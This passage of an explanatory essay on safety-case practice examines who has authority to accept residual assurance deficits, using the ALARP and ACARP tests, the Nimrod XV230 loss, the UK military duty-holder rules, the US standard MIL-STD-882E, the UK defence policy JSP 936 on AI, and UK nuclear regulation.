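# Who has authority to accept residual assurance deficits in a safety case

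## What is a residual assurance deficit, and what does accepting one involve?

A safety case is a reasoned argument, with the evidence behind it, for believing that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Whoever builds or runs a hazardous system writes one to explain why other people can reasonably live and work near it. The practice grew out of disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). Safety cases have since spread to railways, cars, nuclear power, aviation, medical devices and defence.

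No safety case is complete, because tests miss some conditions, analyses rely on assumptions, and money or time runs out. A residual assurance deficit is what the owner of the case still does not know at that point and does not intend to find out. Accepting it means making a recorded decision to put the system into use anyway. Industries that rely on safety cases give this decision to different people. People still disagree about who should make it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

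### A gap in what anyone knows

Much of the vocabulary comes from a small group of safety engineers associated with the University of York. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) divides a safety case into two arguments that engineers had usually combined.

The safety argument is about the system. It starts from a broad claim, for instance that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, and breaks it into claims about each hazard: too much insulin, too little insulin, electric shock and infection. It keeps dividing these claims until each one rests on evidence such as a test report. Something belongs in the safety argument only if it is part of the chain of causes leading to a hazard.

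The confidence argument is about whether to believe the safety argument. The testers may have used a different version of the software from the one on sale, or skipped a step, or someone may have corrupted the results while copying them. The list of hazards may be missing one. Any of these flaws could make the safety argument worthless, even though none of them describes how a pump could hurt a patient. Hawkins and colleagues want a confidence argument wherever an engineer asserts that smaller claims add up to a larger one, that a background document is the right one to rely on, or that a test result proves what it is supposed to prove. The confidence argument should convince a sceptical reader that the assertion has grounds, that the engineer has looked for gaps in it, and that the remaining gaps are too small to worry about.

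Those gaps are called assurance deficits. The 2011 definition, "any knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence", is deliberately wide, so every safety case has some deficits.

One example is a piece of software that must always return a value. If the code contains an infinite loop, the program repeats the same instructions forever and never returns the value. Control-flow analysis, which traces the paths a program can take through its code, would look for such loops. If nobody has done this analysis, the safety argument has a gap. Filling it might produce reassuring evidence or counter-evidence, meaning evidence that the claim is false. Before anyone spends money on the analysis, they should therefore ask how likely it is to find a loop.

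The missing analysis is an assurance deficit, which is different from a risk. A risk is a known chance of harm. If a valve sticks once in every ten thousand uses, an engineer can say how dangerous that is and fit a second valve. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge. The code either contains an infinite loop or it does not, and running the analysis would not change the code. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits*, guidance for autonomous systems, calls this epistemic uncertainty, a term from philosophy. The gap can conceal a risk, but nobody has measured it, so a person who accepts a deficit is relying on somebody's guess about what is unknown. A person who accepts a measured risk knows roughly how much is at stake. Because these judgments differ, someone well qualified to make one may not be well qualified to make the other.

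There are several ways to shrink a deficit without accepting it. Hawkins and colleagues list four:

- change the design, for instance by adding a hardware backup when nobody can show that the software is good enough
- limit the conditions in which people use the system
- add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument
- gather more evidence for the confidence argument, such as wider test coverage

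That list does not include acceptance, but the same researchers later concede that a team could keep generating evidence forever and that someone must judge when to stop. The University of York guidance explicitly lists accepting the associated risk as a strategy, alongside redesign, restriction and filling the gap. It also allows a middle course, in which operators begin under tight restrictions and loosen them as they learn from experience what the designers did not know.

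In the pattern that Hawkins and colleagues propose, a justification for accepting an assurance deficit must show that serious counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the safety argument barely depends on the point, or both. They apply the pattern to an insulin pump. One deficit is that a commercial word processor might have corrupted the design document. Nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor, and testing the finished pump would expose a mismatch between the pump and the document. Another deficit is that patients might alter their pumps. Nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's own consistency checks would very probably detect it and sound an alarm. In both cases, the lack of reports is the weaker justification, because it is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed the problem and reported it.

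Whoever has the authority to accept deficits can accept only those that someone has found. In 2025, Hawkins returns to the pump with a hazard log, the running list of a system's known dangers, that omits allergic reactions to the materials, although earlier pumps had caused them. Until a challenger points this out, the project carries the gap without anyone having decided to accept it. He proposes that developers challenge their own argument at every stage of writing it, and that independent reviewers then do the same, bringing a fresh perspective and knowledge from elsewhere.

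### When a gap may stay open

The test for leaving a gap open draws on a much older test for leaving a risk in place. British safety law requires many risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in Edwards v National Coal Board in 1949, and *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still gives that explanation as the definition. Under it, the owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk in place if these are grossly out of proportion to it.

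That ruling bears on the question of authority in two ways. The court gave the computation to the owner, who would also have to pay for more safety. It also put the burden of proof on the owner, who must be able to show the gross disproportion if anyone asks.

People often confuse ALARP with tolerability. A risk can be as low as anyone can reasonably make it and still be too high for the benefit it brings. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the Ministry of Defence standard that British defence contractors work to, requires risks to life to be both ALARP and tolerable, and requires intolerable risks to be reduced whatever the cost.

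The York group carried this scheme over from risk to evidence. In 2007 the ministry had issued Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4, a safety standard that told contractors what they had to demonstrate and left them to work out how. Projects struggled with this, including the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The ministry commissioned guidance, which appeared in August 2009 as the University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software*. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (2010), by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, summarises it.

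Assurance deficits can be sorted into three classes by their impact on the safety argument. The first step in estimating impact is to judge the importance of the claim that the deficit affects. A claim about a component that does much to prevent accidents matters more than a claim about a minor one. The second step is to judge how much the missing information would change anyone's confidence in that claim.

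A deficit is intolerable if its potential impact is too large for anything to justify accepting it. It is broadly acceptable if its impact is negligible, and nobody needs to spend anything on it. A deficit between these two is potentially tolerable. Under the rule from the coal mine, the developer may leave it unresolved only if resolving it would cost out of proportion to its impact. The bigger the impact, the more the developer should expect to spend. A safety case that meets this test is, in their phrase, "as confident as reasonably practicable", or ACARP.

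Menon and colleagues add that a deficit's class depends on the particular system. The same untested assumption may be broadly acceptable in one aircraft and intolerable in another, so someone has to judge deficits afresh for each system rather than rely on a published list of harmless ones.

ACARP is a sensible extension of ALARP, but it differs in two ways. Money spent under ALARP reduces danger, whereas money spent under ACARP produces information, and the spender cannot know in advance whether the information will be good news, bad news or nothing of interest. ACARP also lacks ALARP's established legal standing. Menon and colleagues present it as similar to ALARP but cite no court ruling on it.

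### A worked example

The arithmetic is short, and it shows where the judgement hides. Every figure in the basic case is invented.

Take the missing control-flow analysis and suppose that it would cost £50,000. There is a 2% chance that it would reveal a fault. If the fault is there and stays there, it carries a 5% chance of causing one death over the life of the system. For the purposes of the sum, a death counts as a loss of £2 million. The expected harm from leaving the gap open is then

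0.02 × 0.05 × £2,000,000 = £2,000.

The analysis costs £50,000, far more than the £2,000 harm, but the legal test is whether the cost is grossly disproportionate. The developer therefore multiplies the harm by a disproportion factor before comparing the two. A factor of 10 gives £20,000, which is still less than the cost of the analysis, so the developer may accept the gap.

Now change one number. If the chance that the analysis would reveal a fault is 20%, the expected harm is £20,000, the factor of 10 raises it to £200,000, and the developer must do the analysis. (Both versions assume that repairing a fault, once found, costs nothing and works perfectly. Real repairs are dearer, which would pull the answer back towards accepting.)

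Both the 2% and the 20% are forecasts of the result of an analysis that nobody has run. Similar projects may offer a hint, and an experienced programmer will have a feeling about the code, but there is no failure rate to look up. With a factor of 10, the two sides balance at exactly 5%. An estimate of 4% instead of 6% therefore saves the company £50,000, and the people who know the code best usually work for that company. It is hard to imagine evidence that would show which of the two estimates is right.

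The factor of 10 is no more certain. HSE states in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross, and that it judges each case individually. It does report rules of thumb, and its nuclear inspectors start from factors that HSE put to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE offers these factors for measures that reduce risk, so applying them to the purchase of evidence goes beyond their intended use, but they give a realistic range to try on the invented case.

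| Disproportion factor | Harm to weigh against £50,000, at a 2% chance of a fault | The same, at a 20% chance | Chance of a fault at which the two sides balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £4,000 | £40,000 | 25% |
| 3 | £6,000 | £60,000 | about 17% |
| 10 | £20,000 | £200,000 | 5% |

At a 20% chance, the developer can leave the gap if the factor is 2, as for members of the public facing a low risk, but not if it is 3, as for employees. The decision can therefore depend on who might die, even when the software is the same.

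Menon and colleagues are wary of such calculations. They accept that a formal cost-benefit analysis is possible in theory, but think a qualitative discussion is often more useful. They are probably right, and a qualitative discussion avoids much false precision. But whoever leads it still has to judge the same quantities, even if only implicitly, and how much evidence is enough is partly a value judgement. Whoever has the authority to set the 20% and the factor of 10 has, in effect, the authority to accept the deficit.

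### Four acts under one word

In ordinary use, "accepting" a deficit can mean at least four different acts, and different people often perform them.

Someone judges the evidence, which in the example means deciding whether 2% is a fair estimate and whether the rest of the safety argument would still hold if there were a hidden loop. Someone owns the risk, which means choosing to go ahead and answering for the consequences. Where the law or the rules forbid the activity without a regulator's release, the regulator must also permit it. Someone also set the standard by deciding which risks are intolerable or what disproportion factor applies, most likely years earlier and without knowing about this software.

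Problems arise when one of these is mistaken for another. For example, an independent reviewer might sign to confirm that a report is accurate, and a manager might later cite the signature as proof that an expert accepted the risk. The Ministry of Defence has tried to prevent this by using a different verb for each kind of signature. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines these verbs. It is a procedure in the ministry's online safety manual for the teams that buy its equipment.

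Under the procedure, a signatory who agrees a document confirms that, to their own knowledge, it fairly represents the current situation. A signatory who endorses it asserts that it meets policy, procedure and good practice. A signatory who authorises it asserts that it may be issued and that they accept responsibility. Only authorising counts as acceptance. By authorising the report, the project member with formally delegated safety responsibility accepts the safety risks associated with the project.

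An earlier edition, the Ministry of Defence's *SMP12* (2007), sets out the whole chain of signatures by role, and that chain fits the four acts fairly well.

| Act | What the person decides | Who does it in the 2007 chain |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the evidence | Whether the report is accurate and its results reasonable | Stakeholders and specialists agree the report; an independent safety auditor checks the process and an independent safety assessor checks the results |
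| Owning the risk | Whether to go ahead and answer for it | The holder of delegated authority authorises the report |
| Permitting the activity | Whether the activity may start | A safety regulator approves the activity on the basis of the report |
| Setting the standard | What counts as enough | Nobody in the chain; a safety authority endorses the report against policy that others have written |

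In 2007 the ministry considered a body a regulator only if it held a "red card", meaning that it could stop the activity. Otherwise, the body was only a safety authority. Even a regulator's approval might be no more than a statement of "no objection", which falls short of taking on the risk.

The Ministry of Defence is equally firm that a project keeps its safety responsibilities. Under both the 2007 and the 2024 procedures, following good advice and complying with a regulator are evidence of good practice, but neither transfers those responsibilities to the adviser or the regulator. The ministry's 2023 standard for contractors similarly states that "only accountable persons can judge if risk is ALARP and tolerable". Contractors can support that judgement, and they have their own duty to reduce the risks they control, but they cannot make the judgement on the ministry's behalf.

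On paper, then, the separation is clean. Some of the details are less so.

ASEMS warns that other defence documents use the same words differently. In the ministry's shipping regulations, for example, the duty holder (the person the rules make answerable for the safety of an activity) "endorses" a safety case report. Readers therefore have to check which rulebook a signatory was using to know what the signature means.

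A safety case is a large and changing body of evidence, so nobody can authorise it as a whole. People instead sign a report that summarises it at one moment. According to the 2024 procedure, the individual who approves the report will probably need a concise executive summary, and a regulator considerably more technical detail. This is reasonable, since senior people are busy and regulators have to check the evidence. But the person who takes on the risk may then know less about the gaps than a regulator who does not take it on, and may not know about them at all if the summary omits them.

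A third question is who decides when to stop the analysis. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence required the leader of the project team to judge how much assurance the system needed and when the safety case was robust enough to end further analysis. That judgement is very close to accepting a residual assurance deficit. The corresponding sentence in the 2024 text gives the decision to "the Project", acting on advice from competent people inside and outside it. One person with delegated authority still authorises the report at the end, but the earlier decision to leave the remaining questions unanswered is no longer assigned to a named post.

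The 2024 procedure does deal openly with going ahead on incomplete information. A project may pass a milestone with "caveats" on its safety case, typically limits on how people may use the equipment until more evidence arrives. Before agreeing to this, the holder of delegated authority should consider how the people who need to know will hear of the limits, how anyone will enforce them, whether the limits create hazards of their own, and whether several of them might interact badly. Project pressure to reach the milestone is no reason to hurry. If the authority holder decides against specialist advice, the reasons must go on record with clear evidence. And if the safety case concludes that the system is not safe enough, that counts as a valid result, and the duty holder decides whether to use the system regardless. (British military aviation arranges its duty holders in tiers.)

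### The York guidance on who decides

The 2009 York guidance covers the first two of the four acts, judging the evidence and owning the risk, and assigns them to different people. As Menon and colleagues describe it, experts such as the independent safety adviser (a role similar to the independent safety assessor) can judge whether the evidence is technically sufficient, but final responsibility for the decision "may be considered a managerial concern".

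The phrase "may be considered" is tentative, and "managerial" is broad. The guidance divides project work into management, assurance (showing that the software is safe) and "ensurance" (building it), but it does not tie management to one side of the contract. Some management decisions could fall to the main contractor, some to the ministry, and some, more likely, to the two together. The expert therefore advises and the manager decides, but the guidance does not specify whose manager. It does require the project to record who took part in every such decision and, where appropriate, to keep the documents behind it, so that someone can trace the decision later and hold people to account.

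Most deficits never reach a special decision. While the developers believe that they have justified every deficit so far, or will do so through work already planned, managers review the safety argument at intervals and let development continue. A project enters what the guidance calls the containment phase when the developers report a deficit that they cannot justify and do not expect to, or when managers find an equally serious problem themselves. The managers then receive the safety case report, an account of the deficit and its known effects on the software and the wider system, and a comparison of possible remedies. They must decide whether any remedy is acceptable, and the guidance gives four possible outcomes.

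The first option is to proceed with no change. It is listed because the guidance uses the same four headings for every management decision, but here the entry is "Not applicable". A manager who follows the guidance therefore cannot ignore an unjustified deficit and proceed.

A second outcome is to repeat some of the work. Development stops until the team has reduced the deficit by other means of verification, because the gap is so serious that anything built on it would be wasted effort. In the loop example, the team would find that so much of the system depends on the returned value that nobody should write another module until someone has checked the code.

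Managers can also terminate the process when nobody has a strategy for reducing the deficit. The next step is to consider changing the software's circumstances and environment, since a program that is not fit for its intended role might still be usable in a less demanding one.

The remaining outcome, proceeding with further risk management, covers two situations. In the first, no task in the present plan would close the deficit, but the managers can add one that would, and development continues in the meantime. In the second, the project has no room for further assurance work, so the deficit will stay. Development may then continue only if someone identifies measures elsewhere in the system that justify leaving it, such as a separate device that supplies a safe value whenever the software fails to return one. Here the York guidance comes closest to letting a manager accept a residual deficit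 that has failed the ordinary test, but the software manager cannot do so alone. The decision needs the cooperation of the other developers and approval across the entire system, because those developers will have to manage a danger that the software team could not rule out.

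## Who accepts remaining uncertainty in defence?

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, describes how an RAF aircraft burned in mid-air when nobody had knowingly accepted the worst gap in its safety case. The review is the main reason that British military aviation now makes a named person responsible for every operating risk to life. In the United States, the people who buy equipment accept its risks, but the people who use it must agree to the larger ones.

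### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire during a mission over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. According to the executive summary of the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and met a hot duct in the fuselage. Engineers had created this danger in stages, fitting one hot-air duct in about 1969, another in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

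Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a project team in the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

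BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the danger of a catastrophic fire around the hot duct, was in both groups. The project had therefore identified the hazard that destroyed XV230, but nobody had assessed it properly. H73 had what the York group calls an assurance deficit, and a careful reader of the hazard list could have seen it.

Three organisations allowed the safety case to be signed off with hazards still open. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative and later signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports. The ministry's project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, also signed without reading the reports carefully. Hugh Pennington's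 *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, gives the signatory's rank as wing commander, a middle-ranking officer. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry audience that the signing took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". This was arguably a worse failure than the careless signature. Nobody had properly assessed the hazard or learned anything reliable about it since, but later readers of the record would have seen a rating instead of a gap, as if the ministry had judged the risk worth running.

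The project team came closest to accepting the uncertainty, because it signed and it chose the rating, but it was relying on the manufacturer's analysis and the adviser's check. The adviser had never clarified its role, and the manufacturer had its customer's signature. Haddon-Cave assigns primary responsibility for the failed safety case to eight people: three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the project team and two people at QinetiQ. Because so many people shared responsibility, each signatory could treat H73 as someone else's problem.

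The people who faced the danger had no say in the Nimrod's safety case. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, had helped to draw it up, and very few people there knew that it existed. Haddon-Cave wanted front-line operators and maintainers to have a major role in future safety cases. He also wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming that a system was safe. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two York engineers, that a safety case should concentrate on decisions, including decisions to accept risk.

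### Named duty holders

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry identify three duty holders in each branch of military aviation: one at the top, one in the organisation that operates the aircraft and one in the unit. The government agreed. The ministry also created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), a regulator inside the ministry but independent of the people who fly, buy and maintain the aircraft. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, which covers events up to 2012, confirms that the ministry had established the duty-holder scheme.

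The head of each armed service is its senior duty holder. An operating duty holder sits below the service chief, followed by a delivery duty holder at unit level. All three belong to the chain of command that flies the aircraft. The project teams that look after the equipment now support the duty holders, whereas in the Nimrod case a project team had settled the outstanding hazards itself. Commanders delegate authority down the chain by letter and remain responsible after doing so.

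The detailed rules are in the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1210* (2026), which reached Issue 10 on 4 June 2026. The Military Aviation Authority's *Notice of Authorized Amendment* (2026) classes this revision as minor. The revision replaces the term "Defence Aviation" with "Defence Air Environment" and leaves the substance unchanged from Issue 9 of *RA 1210*, which appeared in September 2025.

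Under these rules, duty holders are personally accountable, through their superiors, to the Secretary of State for Defence. They may ask someone else to manage a risk, but they still own it. An incoming duty holder should review every existing risk to life and be personally content that each is ALARP and tolerable, so they are not bound by what their predecessor accepted.

An assessor finds the owner of a risk by placing it in a grid. The columns show the severity of the worst credible outcome. "Catastrophic" means three or more deaths among ministry employees engaged in the activity, or a single death among the public. "Critical" means one or two deaths among those employees, or a large number of serious injuries. The other two columns cover smaller numbers of injuries, which are serious in "major" and less serious in "minor".

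| Likelihood | Minor | Major | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least several times a year | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Occasional: one or more times a year | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Remote: one or more times in 10 years | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable: unlikely in 10 years | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The delivery duty holder owns low risks, the operating duty holder owns medium and high ones, and the senior duty holder owns very high ones. A risk's position in the grid determines only who decides, not whether the risk is ALARP or tolerable, so the owner of a "low" risk still has to make that argument. The grid is small because Haddon-Cave recommended at most four rows and four columns, and the regulator hopes a simple grid will encourage people to think instead of relying on prescribed numbers.

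A risk that could provoke a political reaction, such as many deaths in one event, should go to the senior duty holder wherever it falls in the grid. Before accepting it, the senior duty holder should make sure the Secretary of State knows about it and can consider the wider implications. The rule does not require the minister's consent. The service chief, as senior duty holder, still formally decides, but would presumably find it hard to go ahead against the minister's wishes.

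Civilian companies that fly military-registered aircraft have a simpler scheme. One accountable manager owns every operating risk to life, whatever its level.

The rules on records would have made it harder to lose track of the Nimrod gap. Each risk needs a named owner, a date for its next review and a list of proposed safeguards. If an owner rejects a safeguard as grossly disproportionate, the reasons should be recorded. Only the owner can close a risk, and nobody should delete it afterwards. MAA staff inspect these records. Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own a single risk case for each type of aircraft, but under RA 1210 the operating duty holder keeps the records, which leaves the regulator free to criticise them.

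### When nobody knows the likelihood

The grid works well when people roughly know how often something will happen. An assurance deficit often consists of not knowing that.

In a hypothetical case, a new aircraft type has a fuel seal close to a hot duct. A fire there would kill the crew of five, so the severity is catastrophic. Nobody has tested how quickly the seal wears, and the only evidence about the likelihood of a fire is that the fleet has flown for two years without one.

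If fires happen at random at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). The table applies this formula to three possible rates.

| True average rate | Chance of no fire in two years | Row of the grid | Level | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 90% | Improbable | Medium | Operating duty holder |
| Once in 2 years | 37% | Remote | High | Operating duty holder |
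| Once a year | 14% | Occasional | Very high | Senior duty holder |

Two years without an event are consistent with all three rates. The operating duty holder decides if the rating is "remote", and the head of the service decides if it is "occasional". The missing seal test would help settle the rating, so until someone does the test, it is unclear who has the authority to decide that it is unnecessary.

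RA 1210 requires the assessor to use the worst credible outcome for severity but has no matching rule for likelihood. One assessor may enter a best guess and another a cautious upper limit, so the two may send the same hazard to different people. The regulator acknowledges that an assessment is "only an estimate and subject to uncertainty", but the minimum record for each risk has no entry for that uncertainty. The article's principle that risks should sit at the lowest acceptable level probably encourages assessors to choose the lower estimate of likelihood.

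A careful operating duty holder can avoid the problem by referring the risk upwards. The article tells duty holders to know when to do this, and they may refer a risk to inform a superior without transferring ownership. But the operating duty holder must first learn that "remote" was a guess. In this example, it would be safest to choose the owner by the highest rate that the evidence cannot exclude.

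By the same formula, the Nimrod's long service should have given little comfort. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Thirty years without a particular kind of fire are enough to exclude, with 95% confidence, an average rate of one or more such fires every ten years, but not a rate of one every 20 years. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft and its use stayed the same, but the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old when BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004. If that equipment had introduced a fire hazard with an average rate of one fire every ten years, there would still have been a 22% chance of no such fire in those 15 years.

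### Only a court can settle the argument

When a duty holder decides that a risk is ALARP and tolerable, the Military Aviation Authority states that only the courts can settle whether the argument is valid, and only after an accident or incident. It therefore advises duty holders to consider how others would judge the decision if an accident happened.

The regulator may find fault with the records, but a clean inspection does not prove that the duty holder was right. People who study the same accident can also disagree about how to apply the ALARP test. The coroner who investigated the XV230 deaths recommended that the RAF ground the Nimrod fleet until it had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected this because he thought the coroner had misunderstood ALARP. If a coroner could misunderstand the test after an accident, the same mistake is more understandable in a commander who has to apply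 it beforehand.

Whether a risk is tolerable depends on the benefit of taking it. A duty holder may properly accept a risk for an urgent operation and refuse the same risk for a training flight. This is a good reason for giving the decision to a commander, who knows what the flight is for. The engineers know more about the equipment, so the system works only if they pass that knowledge on. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel reported that the regulator still saw a need to clarify responsibilities between duty holders and the organisations that support them.

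### The American chain of acceptance

American practice follows MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's standard for system safety, which uses a grid of severity and likelihood to rate risks as low, medium, serious or high. A 2012 conference briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) lists who could accept each level at that time. The programme manager, who runs a single acquisition programme, accepted low and medium risks. The programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, accepted serious risks. The component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a whole service or agency, accepted high risks.

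All three belong to the organisation that buys the system, whereas British duty holders belong to the one that flies it. The American standard, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a reference page for acquisition staff, requires a "user representative" to take part throughout the life of the system and to concur formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Acceptance without this concurrence is not valid. If this rule had applied to the Nimrod and somebody had rated H73 honestly, the people who flew the aircraft would have known about it.

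The two countries therefore start with different decision-makers, and neither arrangement is obviously better. An American acquisition executive has the engineers and budget to close a gap, but does not fly in the aircraft and may be running a programme that is late and over budget. A British commander is closer to the danger and the benefit, but depends on a project team for evidence and often for repairs.

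In the American grid, as in the British one, an uncertain likelihood can leave it unclear which of two decision-makers has authority to accept the risk. In another 2012 NDIA briefing, a catastrophic outcome is a serious risk if its likelihood is "remote" and a high risk if it is "occasional". Britain defines these two words differently. The user representative must concur in either case.

The timing of acceptance has also changed. An earlier version of the standard defined residual risk as the risk left after a project had applied or exhausted all its safeguards, which suggests a decision near the end of the project. Since March 2007, the department has required acceptance of a risk before exposing people, equipment or the environment to it. A test crew may fly an aircraft long before its design is final, so somebody has to accept the risk of that version for that test. After the equipment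 enters service, accident reports may show that a risk is higher or lower than people had thought, and somebody then has to accept the revised risk.

MIL-STD-882E leaves the list of authorities to the "applicable" instruction in the Department of Defense's 5000 series, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, which describes the September 2023 version. For years that instruction was DoDI 5000.02. Its interim version of November 2013, quoted in NDIA (2014), had the rule on user concurrence in Enclosure 3. The department's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), on the engineering of defence systems, incorporated and cancelled that enclosure in November 2020, so anyone who cites DoDI 5000.02 for the rule today is probably citing the wrong instruction.

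### Unfinished software work as a risk

One rule in MIL-STD-882E deals directly with assurance deficits. Because engineers can rarely estimate a failure rate for software that has never run in service, the standard instead sets a level of rigour, which is the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for enough confidence in a safety-related function. The required level rises with the danger and with how much control the software has over it.

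The standard's Table VI sets out what happens when a project does not do all the checking. Whitford describes its two strictest entries in a conference presentation. If the tasks for the highest level of rigour are unspecified or incomplete, the programme manager must prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance of a high risk. If the tasks for the second level are missing, the manager must do the same for a serious risk. The manager can avoid either assessment by having the work done.

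Suppose the missing control-flow analysis, the search for infinite loops, is one of the tasks for the highest level of rigour. Under Table VI, the gap then counts as a high risk because the work is missing, so nobody has to settle whether the chance of a fault is 2% or 20% to know who has authority. Under the list of authorities in the 2012 briefing, the component acquisition executive can accept the risk if the user representative concurs.

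This solves the problem that the British grid leaves unsolved. The less a project knows about its most critical software, the more senior the person who must decide whether to accept that gap in knowledge. A programme manager can no longer accept it by guessing that the code is probably fine.

The rule is crude, however, because a project that skipped one minor task gets the same label as one that did almost nothing. The label is set by convention rather than measured, so the executive who receives a "high" risk still needs someone to explain what is missing and what it might conceal. A team can also finish every task on the list and remain ignorant about something the list does not cover. A manager who wants to avoid senior attention has a reason to argue, earlier in the project, that the software needs a lower level of rigour. Even so, the rule is worth copying, because it is much easier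 to check whether someone has done a specified task than whether 2% was a fair estimate.

### AI in British defence

Both countries have added AI to these arrangements without creating a separate safety approval system for it. MIL-STD-882E now requires projects to assess hazards from AI and autonomy within the ordinary safety process. The main British policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), keeps the ministry's existing rules on risk and adds requirements for AI, including large language models used for purposes such as personnel work.

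Under JSP 936, confidence in an AI system must match how much people rely on it, and the risk owner must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence supports that confidence. The York guidance left the technical judgement to experts and the decision to managers, but JSP 936 makes the risk owner answerable for both. Senior leaders must still support their decisions with advice from qualified people. Risk owners can no longer use an expert's approval of the evidence as an excuse, but they also need to understand a good deal about machine learning.

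JSP 936 uses the term "assurance risk" for something close to a residual assurance deficit. This is the risk that comes from the limits of the assurance process itself, for example when requirements are imprecise or when nobody can predict what a system will do in a particular case. The ministry must not use AI in applications where this risk is too great, but may tolerate it in others. JSP 936 does not assign this decision to a specific post, so it presumably falls to the risk owner.

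Each major part of the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that suitable assurance is in place. When an AI system moves from one organisation to another, for instance from development to operational use, the receiving officer "must understand and accept the risk". As with incoming duty holders, the new person must make a fresh decision. Similarly, before a project reuses an existing model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. If a private company built the model, the risk owner can meet that duty only with the company's help.

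Ethical approval, which here also covers physical harm, has its own set of levels. The organisation developing or using the system can approve minor and moderate risks, while major risks go to a defence-wide committee. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The ladder handles assurance deficits poorly because projects must rate the risk that would remain if their safeguards were in place and "working as intended". For many AI systems, nobody has established whether the safeguards work. A project with untested safeguards could therefore receive a low rating and a junior approver. Under the American rule for software, a decision with missing evidence about a critical function would go to a more senior approver.

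## Who accepts remaining uncertainty in nuclear power?

In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear site accepts the remaining uncertainty in its safety case. It also needs permission for its more hazardous plans from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the independent nuclear safety regulator. In the United States, the regulator itself must find that a plant is safe enough.

Three companies, known as licensees, hold the site licences for the UK's nuclear power stations, according to the government's *10th CNS UK national report*, and UK law gives them primary responsibility for safety. Every licence carries the 36 standard conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017).

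### Inside the company

In a hypothetical modification, a licensee wants to add an emergency cooling pipe to a working reactor. The usual ultrasonic probe cannot reach one weld, so nobody knows whether it contains a crack.

Under Condition 22, the licensee must classify the modification by its importance to safety and document why it is safe. *Safety cases*, ONR's current guide for inspectors, published in June 2026, expects competent people inside the company to have authority over the case, usually those with direct responsibility for safety. Consultants may do much of the work, but the licensee's own staff must understand the assumptions and be able to act on the results. The people who will operate the pipe should help prepare the case, which nobody at RAF Kinloss had the chance to do for the Nimrod.

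The authors should not leave the weld out. ONR expects them to identify significant uncertainties and weaknesses, describe what they have done or could have done about each one, and explain how they will resolve any open issue that matters for safety. It also tells inspectors how authors tend to hide such things. They play down areas of difficulty, or they put a shortfall that they could easily fix into an action plan with vague dates. (If anyone used AI to draft or analyse the case, the licensee should disclose where and how.)

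A licensee should settle any issue left over from one stage of a project before starting the next, unless it can justify going ahead and has a plan to resolve the issue. This is stricter than the York group's approach, in which an owner may stop looking for evidence once finding more would cost too much. A nuclear licensee that leaves an issue open normally promises to return to it. If a weld will always be inaccessible, the licensee can instead make a cautious assumption, such as that the weld is cracked, and show that the reactor would still be safe.

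Colleagues then check the work, and an independent peer reviewer examines the case. The nuclear industry's 2022 guide to peer review describes the reviewer as the organisation's "independent conscience", but gives the reviewer no power to dictate to the owner of the case. If the reviewer objects that nobody has inspected the weld, the owner decides what to do about it.

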